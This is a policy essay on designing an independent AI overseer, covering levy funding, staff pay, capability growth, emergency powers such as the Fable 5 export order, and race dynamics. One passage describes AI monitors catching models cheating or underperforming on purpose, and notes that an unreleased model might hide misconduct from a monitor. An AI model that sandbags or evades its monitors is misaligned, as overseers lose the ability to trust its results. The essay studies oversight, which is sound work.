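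AI companies mostly arrange their own outside evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices with access like an employee's, and disputes soon followed over what the evaluators could publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares such arrangements to credit ratings before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

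Their paper concerns independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that check whether AI systems meet set standards. Several states have begun to create a role for them. California passed a law in September that lets them earn an official designation but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and choose an evaluator for each job. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for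 finding more faults. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Compulsory funding matters because voluntary funding depends on the donor's continued goodwill. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on the company for further payments.

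The proposal deals well with the problem that undermined credit ratings, because an evaluator gains nothing by pleasing a company that cannot hire it again. It does less to limit the influence that companies exert together. Drug companies do not choose who reviews their products at the US Food and Drug Administration, but they have paid fees towards the reviews since 1992. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data.

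Five AI developers could negotiate in the same way, and would agree among themselves more easily than hundreds of drug companies do. They might accept the fund but press for a small budget, short deadlines or a narrow list of tests. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fees and budget, as the SEC does for the board that oversees American auditors. That would restrain the companies, but it would also let a president who controlled that body withhold money from the evaluators, much as Vought tried to do with the CFPB.

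A pooled levy would limit the companies' influence over their overseer only if the law also set the amount. Congress could set the total for several years, raise it automatically with the cost of staff and computing, and have the Treasury make up any shortfall. The companies would then have little to bargain over from year to year. They could still lobby to change the law, and Congress cut the CFPB's funding cap by nearly half by changing a single number in the statute.

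## Expert staff and the speed of the technology

A secure budget is of little use to an overseer that can't hire people who understand the models it examines. Central banks recruit good economists for less than private finance would pay them, and their knowledge stays useful for decades. An AI overseer would have to compete with some of the world's best-paying employers for people whose knowledge goes out of date much faster.

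### How the Fed attracts experts

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal jobs, is capped at the salary of one rank of senior official, which is $197,200 in 2026 according to FederalPay's *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables* (2026). The Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed's Board pay its staff outside the scale. In April the Board advertised a job in bank supervision policy, *Sr. Financial Institution Policy Analyst* (2026), at $140,500 to $250,400. The top of that range is 27% above the General Schedule's cap and exceeds the $228,000 official salary of the governors the analyst would advise. The Board's pay advantage has grown since 2012, when the top salary for the job's two grades was $178,130 in the Federal Reserve Board's *2012 FR Salary Structures* (2012), about 15% above the cap at the time.

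Other financial regulators have similar exemptions, including the SEC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the CFPB. The SEC gained its exemption in 2002, after about a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000. Departures then slowed, although the end of the dot-com boom had also reduced the number of private jobs available.

Economists also join the Fed for the research. The Board employs more than 400 economists with doctorates, who publish under their own names and can later move to a university. Rogoff was on its staff when he first circulated his paper on the inflation-averse banker. The Board also has plenty of applicants. It estimated that 32,600 people would complete its initial application form, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Refreshes Job Apps for Easier Applicant Experience* (2026).

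A central bank's new recruits can learn almost everything they need to know about monetary policy from journals and textbooks, and commercial banks don't have a better, unpublished theory of inflation. Kydland and Prescott's 1977 argument is still standard teaching. But frontier AI developers keep many of their most important methods secret, so even a very good outside researcher has to guess at them.

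### What AI companies and AI institutes pay

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $107,000 per worker each month, or about $1.3 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Shares and options made up $1.1 billion of that (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*), which leaves roughly $450,000 a year per worker in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. These averages include sales and office staff, so they probably understate what a leading researcher earns.

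Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November made many of these employees rich. Their shares and options were worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), which cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees held more than $10 million each. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the average above $40 million, though several hundred early hires pull it up. Employees built up these holdings over several years, and someone joining now could not expect the same.

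Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, less than half was ordinary civil service pay, and the rest was a special allowance for technical skills. Even with this kind of pay exemption, the institute offered less than $200,000.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to an agency whose ordinary pay bands stop at the General Schedule's ceiling, though government agencies can pay a few senior scientists up to $228,000, according to the Federal Register (2026). The $10 million that Congress allowed the center in fiscal 2024 would cover 50 salaries at the General Schedule's ceiling, with nothing left for computers or offices. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, it would cover fewer than eight people.

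| Job | Yearly pay | Share of Anthropic's average |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling | $197,200 | 15% |
| Senior federal scientist, maximum | $228,000 | 18% |
| Senior analyst at the Fed's Board, maximum | $250,400 | 19% |
| Anthropic average, without shares | about $450,000 | 35% |
| Anthropic average, with shares | about $1.3 million | 100% |

The Anthropic figures include benefits and payroll tax, which the government salaries leave out, so the table somewhat exaggerates the gap.

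### How much a pay exemption would help

Raising the pay ceiling to the Fed's maximum would add $53,200 to a salary. That is about 5% of the gap between the General Schedule and Anthropic's average, or a fifth if shares are left out. The increase might win over a university researcher or a security specialist at an ordinary software company, but it would hardly matter to someone with an offer from Anthropic.

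Congress could allow much higher pay. Suppose an overseer with $200 million a year employs 120 experts. Paying them the Fed's maximum would cost $30 million a year, while paying them Anthropic's average would cost about $155 million, more than three quarters of the budget. Politicians would also have to defend paying inspectors three times as much as the president. They have tolerated high pay on a smaller scale. The chair of the board that oversees American auditors earned about $670,000 for years. A private body funded by industry could pay more, which is a practical advantage of the FINRA model.

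### Reasons to accept less

An overseer can offer experts the chance to do public service and to see every developer's unreleased models, whereas a company's employees see only their own company's. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. The institute's research is some evidence that it has attracted capable people, though two senior recruits don't prove that an overseer could hire dozens more. The institute has published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, so it can offer scientists some of the academic recognition that the Fed does.

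The AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight vacancies in October 2026. At least half were only invitations to register interest, including the one for research director. The short list could mean that the institute had filled most of its jobs or that it could not afford to hire many more people.

The Anthropic listing might help with recruitment, because someone with $10 million can afford a few years on a public salary. The company reportedly let employees other than its founders sell a limited part of their holdings from the first day of trading (IANS, *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires*, 2026). An employee who became an inspector would have to sell the rest before judging the company. US federal officials can defer capital gains tax on shares that ethics rules make them sell, provided they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. On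 a $10 million gain, that defers about $2.4 million in federal tax. But employees who leave usually lose any shares they have not yet earned, which may be most of a recent hire's package.

Short appointments would make the sacrifice smaller and bring in fresh knowledge. A 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to four years while the home institution keeps paying them. The law does not cover companies, whose staff have the most recent experience with frontier models and also the clearest conflicts of interest. An AI overseer could give its board the long terms of central bank governors while replacing many of its technical staff every few years.

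Staff on short appointments will need another job afterwards, often at an AI company. In American banking, a senior examiner must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined, but they can still choose from thousands of others. If an AI overseer barred its staff from all frontier developers for a year, an expert could lose $1.3 million, more than they would earn in five years at the Fed's maximum salary. Few people would take a two-year job on those terms. The overseer could instead bar staff only from the companies they had inspected, and pay their salary while they waited. This would cost them less and still discourage the most obvious favours.

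### Five doublings in eighteen months

A well-staffed overseer could still be too slow. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take, and count a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

Suppose a new law gives developers 18 months before its rules start. The best public models could already complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If that limit kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times before the rules began, reaching about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

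A 32-fold increase in task length means that legislators might write rules for models quite unlike the ones the rules would eventually cover. It does not make AI 32 times as dangerous, because task length is not a measure of risk. A model could spend months on harmless bookkeeping, while another might give a terrorist the one missing piece of advice in a minute.

The factor also depends on which trend one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months in its earlier data for 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of only about 7 over 18 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which would put the factor between 23 and 47. The task lengths were much less certain and could be off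 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Ordinary work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's data with companies' records of what AI had done for their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI recorded and 41 times those Google recorded. The factor of 32 is therefore a better guide to progress on well-defined tasks than to what an office could hand over to AI.

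Even the slower estimates are fast compared with legislation. The British institute found that recent models with downloadable weights matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models as capable as the ones that prompted the law could be available for anyone to download long before its rules took effect.

The Fed's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, about six and a half weeks apart. At METR's latest rate, task length would grow by about a third between meetings. Over a governor's fourteen-year term it would double 47 times, a more than 100 trillion-fold increase, which mostly shows that the trend is useless over that long a period. A governor appointed in 2012 joined a Fed that was aiming for 2% inflation, and it still is. Nobody could say with similar confidence what a member of an AI board appointed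 in 2026 would be doing in 2040.

An overseer could sensibly revise its tests at eight meetings a year if the law let it do so without formal rulemaking each time. Congress could also let inspections begin as soon as the law passed and delay only the rules that companies need time to prepare for. Inspectors could then at least learn about new models while lawyers drafted the rules.

### Tests that take longer than the progress they measure

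Faster progress also makes testing more expensive. Most of the tasks behind METR's first estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

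If tasks became 32 times as long, the same exercise would cost at least $32 million. Each attempt would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI could manage would roughly triple in that time. Spending more to hire more people would not make any one attempt shorter, so an overseer would have to rely more on estimates, or on tests that don't need a human comparison.

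### Letting AI do some of the checking

An overseer could use AI to make up for a shortage of staff. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, it had an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The British institute's AI monitor does similar work. AI is already useful for finding known kinds of misconduct, because human inspectors could never read so much text.

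AI models have been much less useful for deciding what to look for. As part of its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may improve quickly, but for now an overseer needs experts to decide which dangers to test for.

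The overseer would also have to rent the AI models it uses for monitoring from the companies it inspects. A model might overlook faults in a closely related model, and a developer's unreleased model may be better at hiding misconduct than a public model is at finding it. Using a rival developer's model as the monitor would help with the first problem, but the second requires access to the strongest models inside the companies. The overseer would also need to know how much its monitors miss, and METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes methods for measuring this as still under development.

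### Early access and the company's own process

Outside evaluators have shown that a small organisation can learn a great deal if a company gives it access. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026 and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. An overseer relying on public models and company announcements would have had much weaker grounds for such an estimate.

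An overseer with this kind of access still needs enough experts to use it well in the time available. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators may see and demanding results on very short deadlines. With a legal right of access, the overseer would not need a company's goodwill, but it would have to keep enough people ready to start work whenever a developer finished a model.

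An overseer might need fewer frontier experts if it mainly judged whether companies had sound safety procedures. METR did some of this with GPT-5, when OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how far the test results could be trusted. The answers increased METR's confidence in the results. An experienced auditor could ask many such questions without knowing how to train a model. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act, but not because they lacked technical brilliance.

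But a checklist would probably have missed the universal jailbreak that the British institute found in GPT-5.5, because finding it required people who knew how to attack a model. An overseer therefore needs some staff with frontier expertise and many more who are good at ordinary supervision. If 20 of its 120 experts earned Anthropic's average and the other 100 earned the Fed's maximum, their pay would total about $51 million a year, about a quarter of a $200 million budget.

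## Emergency powers and accountability afterwards

An AI overseer will sometimes have to act before its experts have finished their tests, however many it hires. Central banks face the same difficulty in a financial panic, when a large firm may have only a weekend left before it fails. American law lets the Fed lend first in such a crisis and answer for it later.

### The Fed's emergency lending power

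Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, lets the Fed lend to businesses that aren't banks. In early 2008, the Fed could make such a loan if five members of its Board voted for it and found that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", the borrower couldn't get enough credit elsewhere, and the regional Reserve Bank making the loan was satisfied with the collateral. No one outside the Fed had to approve the loan. According to Sastry (2018), the power had gone unused for more than seventy years.

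The investment bank Bear Stearns was running out of cash that March. On Friday the 14th, the Fed lent it $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, and got the money back on Monday. Only four governors were available to vote, so the Fed approved the loan under a separate emergency provision. Over the weekend, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns if the Fed helped with about $30 billion of assets that JPMorgan did not want. The Fed could legally lend but not buy such assets, so the New York Fed lent $28.8 billion to a new company, which bought the assets and pledged them as collateral. JPMorgan lent the rest and agreed to take the first losses. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chair, said the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

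On 15 September a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy with $639 billion of assets after it failed to find a buyer and the Fed did not rescue it. Fed officials later said that Lehman had too little sound collateral, so a loan big enough to save it would have been illegal. The economist Laurence Ball went through the records for a 2018 book and concluded that Lehman had enough collateral, that officials had never seriously checked, and that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had in effect made the decision, although he had no legal role in it.

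The next day the Fed offered to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities for banks around the world. It judged AIG's ordinary insurance businesses valuable enough to secure the loan. In return the government took 79.9% of the company. Later help from the Fed and the Treasury brought the total commitment to AIG to about $182 billion. Total lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion that November, according to Labonte's *Federal Reserve* (2015).

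### How the Fed answered for 2008

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reported in January 2011. Its majority concluded that saving Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG had added to the panic, because nobody could tell what the government would do next. In July 2011 the Government Accountability Office published an audit, ordered by Congress, of the Fed's emergency lending. Its recommendations included having the Fed write down its justification each time it used section 13(3).

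The courts were less helpful. A company run by Maurice Greenberg, AIG's former chief executive, owned a large block of AIG shares and sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge ruled that section 13(3) had not authorised the Fed to take ownership of a borrower. But he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his ruling on the takeover as well, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue. Nearly nine years after the takeover, no binding judgment had settled whether it was lawful.

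Taxpayers made a profit on the 2008 rescues, as the St. Louis Fed's *A Look at the Fed's Emergency Lending Programs* (2020) points out, but the Fed was still widely criticised for them. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress kept the five-vote rule and added new limits, which appear in the text of the law that the Federal Reserve publishes:

- A lending programme must be open to a broad class of borrowers. The Fed may not design one to save a single company from bankruptcy, or lend to an insolvent firm.
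- The Treasury secretary must approve each programme in advance.
- Within seven days of authorising help, the Fed must tell two congressional committees who received it, how much, on what terms and why. It must send updates every 30 days.

These limits have mostly held. In 2020 the Fed opened sixteen emergency lending facilities. Lev Menand, a law professor, found in *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis* that ten of them went beyond the Fed's traditional role, and that Congress's pandemic relief law had quietly suspended several restrictions on the Fed's lending. That November Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, whose approval the Fed needed, refused to extend the facilities that the relief law had funded, although the Fed said publicly that it wanted to keep them. Congress then barred the Fed from reopening several of them (Labonte 2021).

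In March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Treasury approved a Fed lending programme open to banks in general. The Fed lent against government bonds at face value, although many were trading well below that. The terms were generous, but no single firm got its own rescue. Dodd-Frank therefore seems to have stopped the Fed from repeating what it did for AIG, but it also gave a member of the elected government a veto over the Fed's emergency lending.

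### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The closest AI counterpart to these weekends began at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. A few days earlier the company had released Claude Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos 5, its more capable cybersecurity system. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

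The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreign nationals of every country and named no military-intelligence use. It also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. Both grounds depend on treating a reply to a prompt as an export. A user of Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, and the department had previously treated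 cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein found the department's authority plausible, but noted that in January the House had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access.

#### What the two sides said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later gave some, saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

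Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also saw no risk beyond those that other public models pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The public evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government never published its own evidence.

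#### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to watch for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use of its models, and to help write standards for later ones. Quartz (2026) reported that Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still restricted that month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

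The order received little review afterwards. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions about its legal authority, its evidence and who could lift it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a software company, sued the government. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the order. A judge might have had little room to rule anyway, because the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the statute under which courts usually review agencies' decisions.

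The fullest official account came at a House budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm.

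### The OpenAI restriction that nobody ordered

OpenAI's case left even less to review. In late June it announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited the strongest version to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Federal experts tested the model, company engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July.

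Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to release a model. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official pointed out that Trump's June executive order on voluntary testing rules out compulsory licensing.

OpenAI received no order, so the official may have been right in a narrow legal sense. But the company had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Such a request is hard to refuse, and it is also hard to challenge because no official has to sign it.

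Ball could argue about Lehman because the law specified who should decide and the officials involved later testified under oath. The Fed's critics also knew which governors had voted for the AIG loan. By contrast, an inquiry into the GPT-5.6 delay would first have to establish whether anyone in government had made a decision. Thomas observes that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working.

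### Emergency clauses on offer

The proposals for an AI overseer would give such decisions a clearer basis, but they differ on how much evidence the government should need.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed lending since 2010 | "Unusual and exigent" circumstances | Five governors and the Treasury secretary | No fixed date, but programmes must end in a "timely and orderly fashion" | Report to Congress within 7 days |
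| Commerce Department letter | Risk of military-intelligence use | The department | No known limit | Exempt from the usual court review |
| Sunstein's commission | "Imminent or catastrophic threats" | The commission | None given | Courts, "probably" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Presumably for the court to set | Before the order takes effect |

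Sunstein wants Congress to grant emergency powers explicitly, though he thinks an agency could already issue some urgent rules without the usual public comment. His trigger for emergency powers is broad because a threat need only be catastrophic or imminent. It would cover a catastrophic threat that might take years to arrive, or an imminent threat of something fairly minor.

Anthropic's draft bill combines the two conditions. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 order would clearly have failed that test. An order against a truly dangerous model might also fail, because the government would have to prove its case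 while people were already using the model, and the company would hold much of the evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would all let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would remove most of the need for an emergency power to block releases. The regulator would still need an emergency power for models found to be dangerous after approval or used only inside a company. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and in an emergency before then the government might well use export controls again.

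A compromise between Sunstein's clause and Anthropic's would let an order take effect at once but make it expire quickly. American temporary restraining orders already work this way. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts at most 14 days, with one extension of the same length. An AI overseer's order could also last 14 days, after which the overseer would need to persuade a judge, with written evidence, to keep the order in force. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend the Fable 5 order in court by 26 June, the day the department began to relax it.

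### When acting first makes sense

An official deciding whether to pause a model might pause a harmless one or leave a dangerous one in use. Suppose the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 20. Pausing then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If a court would end a mistaken pause in half the time, that mistake does only 0.5 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. Quick review therefore protects the company and also makes it reasonable for the overseer to act on weaker evidence.

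A judge who required a better-than-even chance of disaster would leave a model in use even if that chance were 40%, eight times the first threshold. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how courts read the word "risk" in Anthropic's draft.

The calculation changes if the overseer can also reverse a mistaken release. Anthropic was able to cut off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If an overseer could withdraw a dangerous model after only a quarter of the damage, the harm from leaving it in use would fall from 20 to 5, and the threshold for pausing it beforehand would rise to 1/6, or about 17%. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and the harm remains 20. The best time for an overseer to act first and justify the decision later is therefore just before publication. Even a model that stays on the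 company's computers can do irreversible harm, for instance by helping someone design a virus, so the ability to switch it off is only a partial safeguard.

In 2008, acting was the more reversible choice for the Fed, since AIG could repay a loan but nobody could bring Lehman back. With frontier AI, restricting is usually the more reversible choice because an overseer can lift the restriction later, so accountability afterwards suits restrictions better than permissions. For example, an overseer might waive its tests during a cyberattack to get a new model to the people defending power stations. That might be the right decision, but if the developer released the weights and the model proved dangerous, an inquiry a year later could only establish who was to blame, not undo the release.

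#### Pauses that do lasting harm

One objection to pauses is that they do harm, some of it permanent. Pausing a medical model, for example, could lead to deaths. Software flaws that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have found in those eighteen days stayed open, and an attacker could have used them. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Claims Journal reported that Sacks, who had defended the Fable 5 order, complained in July that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

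These costs are a good reason to put short time limits on emergency powers, but not to withhold them, because most of the costs grow with the length of the pause. Anthropic recovered from an eighteen-day pause well enough to list its shares five months later. A small developer with one product might not survive a pause that long, and an overseer that could renew its orders indefinitely could ruin even a large developer. The law could provide compensation when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis. The payments would also give the overseer's critics a figure to debate, but if they were too large, the overseer might be afraid to act at all.

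### Emergencies as a way to take control

An emergency power is also a bargaining tool. AIG's directors agreed to give up most of their company because the alternative was bankruptcy that night. Anthropic was much less desperate in June, but it still made promises to get its models back, and the government did not have to show that it was entitled to those promises.

An administration could use such leverage to punish a critic. Before the Fable 5 order, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it proved the Pentagon had been right to cut the company off. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and the administration had a stated security reason, but outsiders cannot tell because the letter was secret and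 lacked detailed evidence. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should work even under a hostile administration, and praises a whistleblower bill that lets employees go to federal court if the Labor Department has not ruled within 180 days. A similar deadline would suit emergency orders, since it would stop officials from avoiding review by doing nothing.

The more serious danger is that a government declares an emergency to take over a developer. Trump has already suggested that the government own stakes in leading AI companies, although he described this as a way to share their gains with the public. The AIG bailout shows how an emergency could lead to government ownership. The government acquired four-fifths of the company within a day, under a law that mentioned only loans, and no shareholder got a remedy.

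In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the US Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. The owners got their mills back in much the same condition. A government that held a frontier AI developer for eight weeks could copy its model weights, and returning the company would not undo the copying. An emergency clause for an AI overseer should therefore let the overseer stop a model and preserve the evidence, but never run or copy the model or take shares in its owner.

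## Race pressure and national-security overrides

A government might stop an overseer from restricting a model on the grounds that a rival country won't restrict its own. Central banks seldom face that argument, since a country benefits from low inflation whatever its neighbours do. But central banks have given way to governments in wartime, and some countries have legal procedures for overruling them.

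### Acting alone

Suppose low inflation is worth 4 to a country and high inflation is worth 0. Ignoring smaller effects on trade and exchange rates, countries A and B face these payoffs:

| | B keeps inflation low | B lets inflation rise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps inflation low** | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 0 |
| **A lets inflation rise** | A 0, B 4 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better in the top row whatever B does. Its only problem is time inconsistency, which makes it hard to stay there. An independent central bank can help with that.

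With AI, each country's payoff may also depend on the other's choice:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

An independent overseer could hold country A to the top row here too, but A would then be worse off by 1 whatever country B did. Both countries would prefer 3 each to 1 each, but neither can reach that outcome by binding only itself.

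Two American companies can face the same incentives to race as an American and a Chinese laboratory. An American overseer could solve the problem between the two American companies by ordering both to slow down, but it has no such authority over a laboratory in China.

A could instead promise to slow down only if B does. B would then get 3 by slowing down and 1 by racing, so it would slow down if it believed the promise. But once B has slowed down, A can gain by racing, so B has reason to doubt the promise. An independent overseer could make it more believable, provided each side could check the other's actions. Delegation would then be useful as part of an international agreement, but not as a substitute for one. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides.

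### What models of the race find

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies deciding when to release an AI system. Each system improves with time, but at a slowing rate, and does less harm as it improves. The first company to release gets most of the market. Both would like to wait, but each fears that the other will release just before it does, so both release too early.

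In Qi's worked example, the first of two companies to release gets 70% of the market. Both release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units, when their systems have reached about 32% of their potential quality. Society would do best if they waited until 2.64, when quality would be about 93%.

A minimum quality standard solves this problem in the model, but a compulsory waiting period can make it worse. If companies must freeze a system when they submit it for review, they submit earlier to keep their place in the race. With a waiting period of 0.19, both systems still come out at 0.38, but with only 17% of their potential quality. Hassabis's plan for developers to submit models before release could have this effect. Qi notes that the harm disappears if companies can keep improving a system during the review, though reviewers would then be testing an outdated version.

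Qi assumes that better systems are safer, which makes sense if the concern is errors and unreliable answers, but not if the concern is that a more capable model will let malicious users do more damage. Qi also points out that a standard applies only where the regulator has authority, so companies may release models earlier elsewhere.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which skipping precautions makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast, self-interest is enough to make companies careful when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, companies skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them. Below 33%, skipping precautions is best for everyone in the model,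 so punishing it does harm.

Regulators rarely know which of these situations they are in. Han and colleagues therefore suggest letting companies choose whether to promise to take precautions, and punishing only those that break the promise. The punishment could come from a rival or an institution outside the race, such as the United Nations. But in their model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it. If it also killed bystanders, skipping precautions would stop being best for everyone at a risk much lower than 33%.

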